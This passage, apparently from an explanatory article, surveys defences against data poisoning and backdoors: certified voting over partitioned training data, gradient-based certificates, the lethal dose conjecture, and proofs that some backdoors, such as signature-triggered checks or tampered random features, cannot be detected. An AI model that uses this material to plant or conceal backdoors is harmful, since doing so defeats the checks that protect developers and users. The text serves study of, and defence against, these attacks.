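Inserting or deleting one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers judge a kettle, and 61 vote "safe", 34 "dangerous" and 5 "unclear". The worst single change moves a vote from "safe" to "dangerous", which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 27. After 13 changes the vote is at worst 48 to 47, and "safe" still wins. A fourteenth change could make it 47 to 48. The certified count is therefore 13, and in general it is

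⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer first subtracts one from the gap. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two groups, so 13 changes cover only six replacements.

This result holds between any two training sets that differ by at most 13 examples, so the developer does not need a clean copy of the data to use it. If the attacker made no more than 13 changes to her set, the clean set would have produced the same answer. Triggers do not change the calculation, because a triggered input is voted on like any other. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data.

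Levine and Feizi tested the method on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). At least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against the number of insertions or deletions shown in the last column.

| Dataset | Groups | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
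| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The certified count can never exceed half the number of groups, so certifying many changes requires many groups, which leaves fewer examples for each classifier. Digits are easy enough to classify that 20 images per classifier still produce a good vote. With photographs, the classifiers become too weak to agree, and even the best setting certifies only nine changes, or 0.018 percent of the training set.

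The guarantee holds against any attacker who can only add or remove training data, whatever she writes and however much she knows. Reordering the data does not help her either, because the developer sorts it. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls the training program, since she can train all the classifiers on the same poisoned data.

### Certificates from the training steps

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, derive certificates from gradient training itself. They calculate a range for each weight, rather than a single value, that is guaranteed to contain the weight whatever the attacker did within her budget.

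A model with a single weight shows how this works. At each step, training averages the gradients of ten examples and moves the weight by 0.1 times that average. The developer limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the attacker may replace one example in every batch. She can therefore change the average by at most 0.2 and the weight by at most 0.02 per step. If nothing else changed, the weight after 50 steps would be within 1 of its clean value. The developer could then certify any answer that stays the same for every weight in that range.

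In practice, once the weight is uncertain, the gradients of the honest examples are also uncertain, and the range has to widen to allow for this. Over the 143,000 batches of a run like Pythia's, with billions of weights, the range could grow until it contained models that give almost any answer. The developer would then have no certificate, even if no real attack worked.

Researchers have since extended this kind of analysis. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) brings data poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of chosen examples) into one framework. All three depend on how much a few examples can change the finished model. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

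### Why text is hard to certify

A vote needs a short list of possible answers. Even without an attack, 100 language models asked to describe Halden kettles will probably write 100 different descriptions, and none will win a majority. The developer could hold a vote on every token instead, but then the certified count for an answer is the lowest count among its tokens. Synonyms also split the vote. If 40 models continue with "safe", 35 with "fine" and 25 with other words, "safe" leads by only 5 votes and the certified count is 2, although most of the models agree about the kettles.

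She could also have a judge decide whether each model's answer asserts a fire risk, and hold the vote on those decisions. This would certify a yes or a no, but she would still need a text to show the customer. Any text she took from one of the models would be uncertified, since that model might be poisoned. Random sampling also makes the answers vary without any attack, unless she fixes the random numbers.

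Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing Olmo 3's mix of 6 trillion tokens among 500 models would give each about 12 billion tokens, the amount Souly and colleagues used for models with 600 million weights. The total cost of training need not rise, because each document is still used once. But the developer would have 500 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run them all for every token.

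Data curation can also violate the certificate's requirement that a planted document affect only its own group. If the developer removes duplicates across the whole corpus, a planted copy may cause the software to discard an honest document from another group. A quality filter trained on the corpus could spread one document's influence much further.

Fine-tuning looks more promising. A developer could divide 20,000 prompt-and-answer pairs into 100 groups of 200 and fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each. A unanimous vote among the copies would certify an answer against about 50 inserted pairs. The certificate would not cover poison already in the base model, which all 100 copies would share.

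### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning the best possible defence can withstand. Let n be the number of clean examples the best possible learner needs to answer a particular question reliably. The paper conjectures that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n insertions and deletions. The attacker in this setting knows the distribution of the clean data.

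Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, there are m equally common questions with unrelated answers. A learner must see a question in training to know its answer, which takes about m examples. In a training set of N examples, about N/m concern any given question, and an attacker who rewrites them controls the learner's answer to it.

Halden resembles this case if other documents contain no clues about its kettles. If 250 of 100 million documents are about Halden, a learner has to read about 400,000 on average to find one. The lethal dose, N/n, is then 100,000,000/400,000 = 250. If the corpus grows to 10 billion documents with the same share about Halden, the lethal dose rises to 25,000.

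Under the conjecture, the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of documents was enough at every size. The two are compatible because the conjecture limits the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training, which may fail long before that limit.

If a voting scheme trains each model on a separate 12 billion tokens, a corpus of 12 billion tokens supports only one model, and 250 documents can backdoor it. A corpus of 12 trillion tokens supports 1,000 models, and the same documents can reach at most 250 of them, so the attacker loses the vote if the other models agree. Reaching a model is also not enough to backdoor it, because 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor in a model of that size. If that holds for every model in the vote, the attacker needs more than 100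 documents in each of at least 500 models, or over 50,000 in total, while she may need only 250 to backdoor an ordinary model trained on the whole corpus.

Wang and colleagues note that, if the conjecture is true, voting over separate groups comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. They also cite Gao and colleagues' earlier result that a defence exists whenever the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, which includes any fixed budget. A learner that learns more from each example can use smaller groups, which allows more votes. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness of Levine and Feizi's method on the photographs, and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, by changing only how they varied the training images, without losing accuracy.

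Whether a larger corpus helps also depends on the type of question. It can protect even an ordinary model's answers about Halden, but it helps against a nonsense trigger only if the developer limits how much each document can influence the result, as a vote does. Nobody has proved that the conjecture extends to language models, and the relevant n is unknown for almost any question a user might ask.

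The conjecture also concerns only one question at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks meant to cause errors in general, because the poison that ruins one answer may not combine with the poison that ruins another. In the image experiments, spoiling one subject took far less poison than damaging the whole generator, which fits this argument.

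### Backdoors that no test can find

Certificates are of little use to a company that hired an outside trainer or downloaded a checkpoint, because it did not control the training and can only examine the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this examination must fail for some backdoors.

The first construction uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody without the secret key can forge a signature in a realistic amount of time. The attacker adds a check to the classifier that reads part of each input as a signature on the rest and changes the answer if the signature is valid. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference.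 A signature copied from a captured input would not work on another, because it is valid only for the message it signs.

This construction can add a backdoor to any machine learning model, including a transformer, but it hides the backdoor only from testers without access to the model's internals. Someone who could read the whole program might find the signature check.

The second construction applies to learners that draw a set of features at random and then learn only how much weight to give each. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random draw. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data. A buyer might prevent this by supplying the random numbers. The proof does not extend to ordinary transformers, which learn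 their features during training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes an attack in which Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that even a tester who has the weights cannot elicit the payload. This attack requires control of the weights, which a supplier or an insider may have but a website commenter does not.

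Kaneko argues that poisoning cannot achieve the same thing when information about the trigger enters training only through the labels. The attacker's training procedure takes labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, and produces a model that tells them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recognise triggers just as well. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the victim's model will not learn it either.

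To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. On the hard rule, both stayed at about 50 percent, or chance level, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

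This argument assumes that the defender already has examples identified as triggers. A developer who has never seen the attacker's nonsense string has none, and finding the first may be the hardest part. The proof also does not cover attacks in which the attacker uses a secret to design poisoned inputs that differ from the triggers she will use later. Kaneko's result therefore removes one obstacle to reconstructing a trigger, but does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

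### A game for the defender

A defender who can recognise the trigger when it arrives may not need to find it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

1. The attacker chooses an honest function, such as a classifier.
2. The challenger draws a trigger at random from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on almost all other inputs.
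4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

If the functions are easy to learn, the defender can win by making a copy. She uses the function she received to label new ordinary inputs, then trains a model on them. Those inputs almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour. She flags the input she was given if the copy and the original disagree on it.

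Christiano and colleagues found that, with unlimited computing time, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computing time, some classes can be defended even though they can't be learned. But defence becomes impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. Kaneko explains that this negative result relies on a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, and covers circuits of any practical size.

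The game fits a supplier or an insider, because the attacker writes the whole function. She has more power than someone who can only poison data, but she cannot choose her trigger. The game therefore excludes attacks that use a trigger the attacker picked, such as a nonsense string or a company name, and a defence that succeeds in the game may not stop them.

Large transformers can probably represent obfuscated programs, so no efficient defence is likely to work against every backdoor that someone could write into one. A backdoor learned from poisoned documents may be less well hidden, since ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate anything. The copying defence is harder to use on a language model than on a simple classifier. The copy would be another language model, trained on the suspect model's answers, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that it might pick up the planted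 behaviour from text that shows no sign of it.
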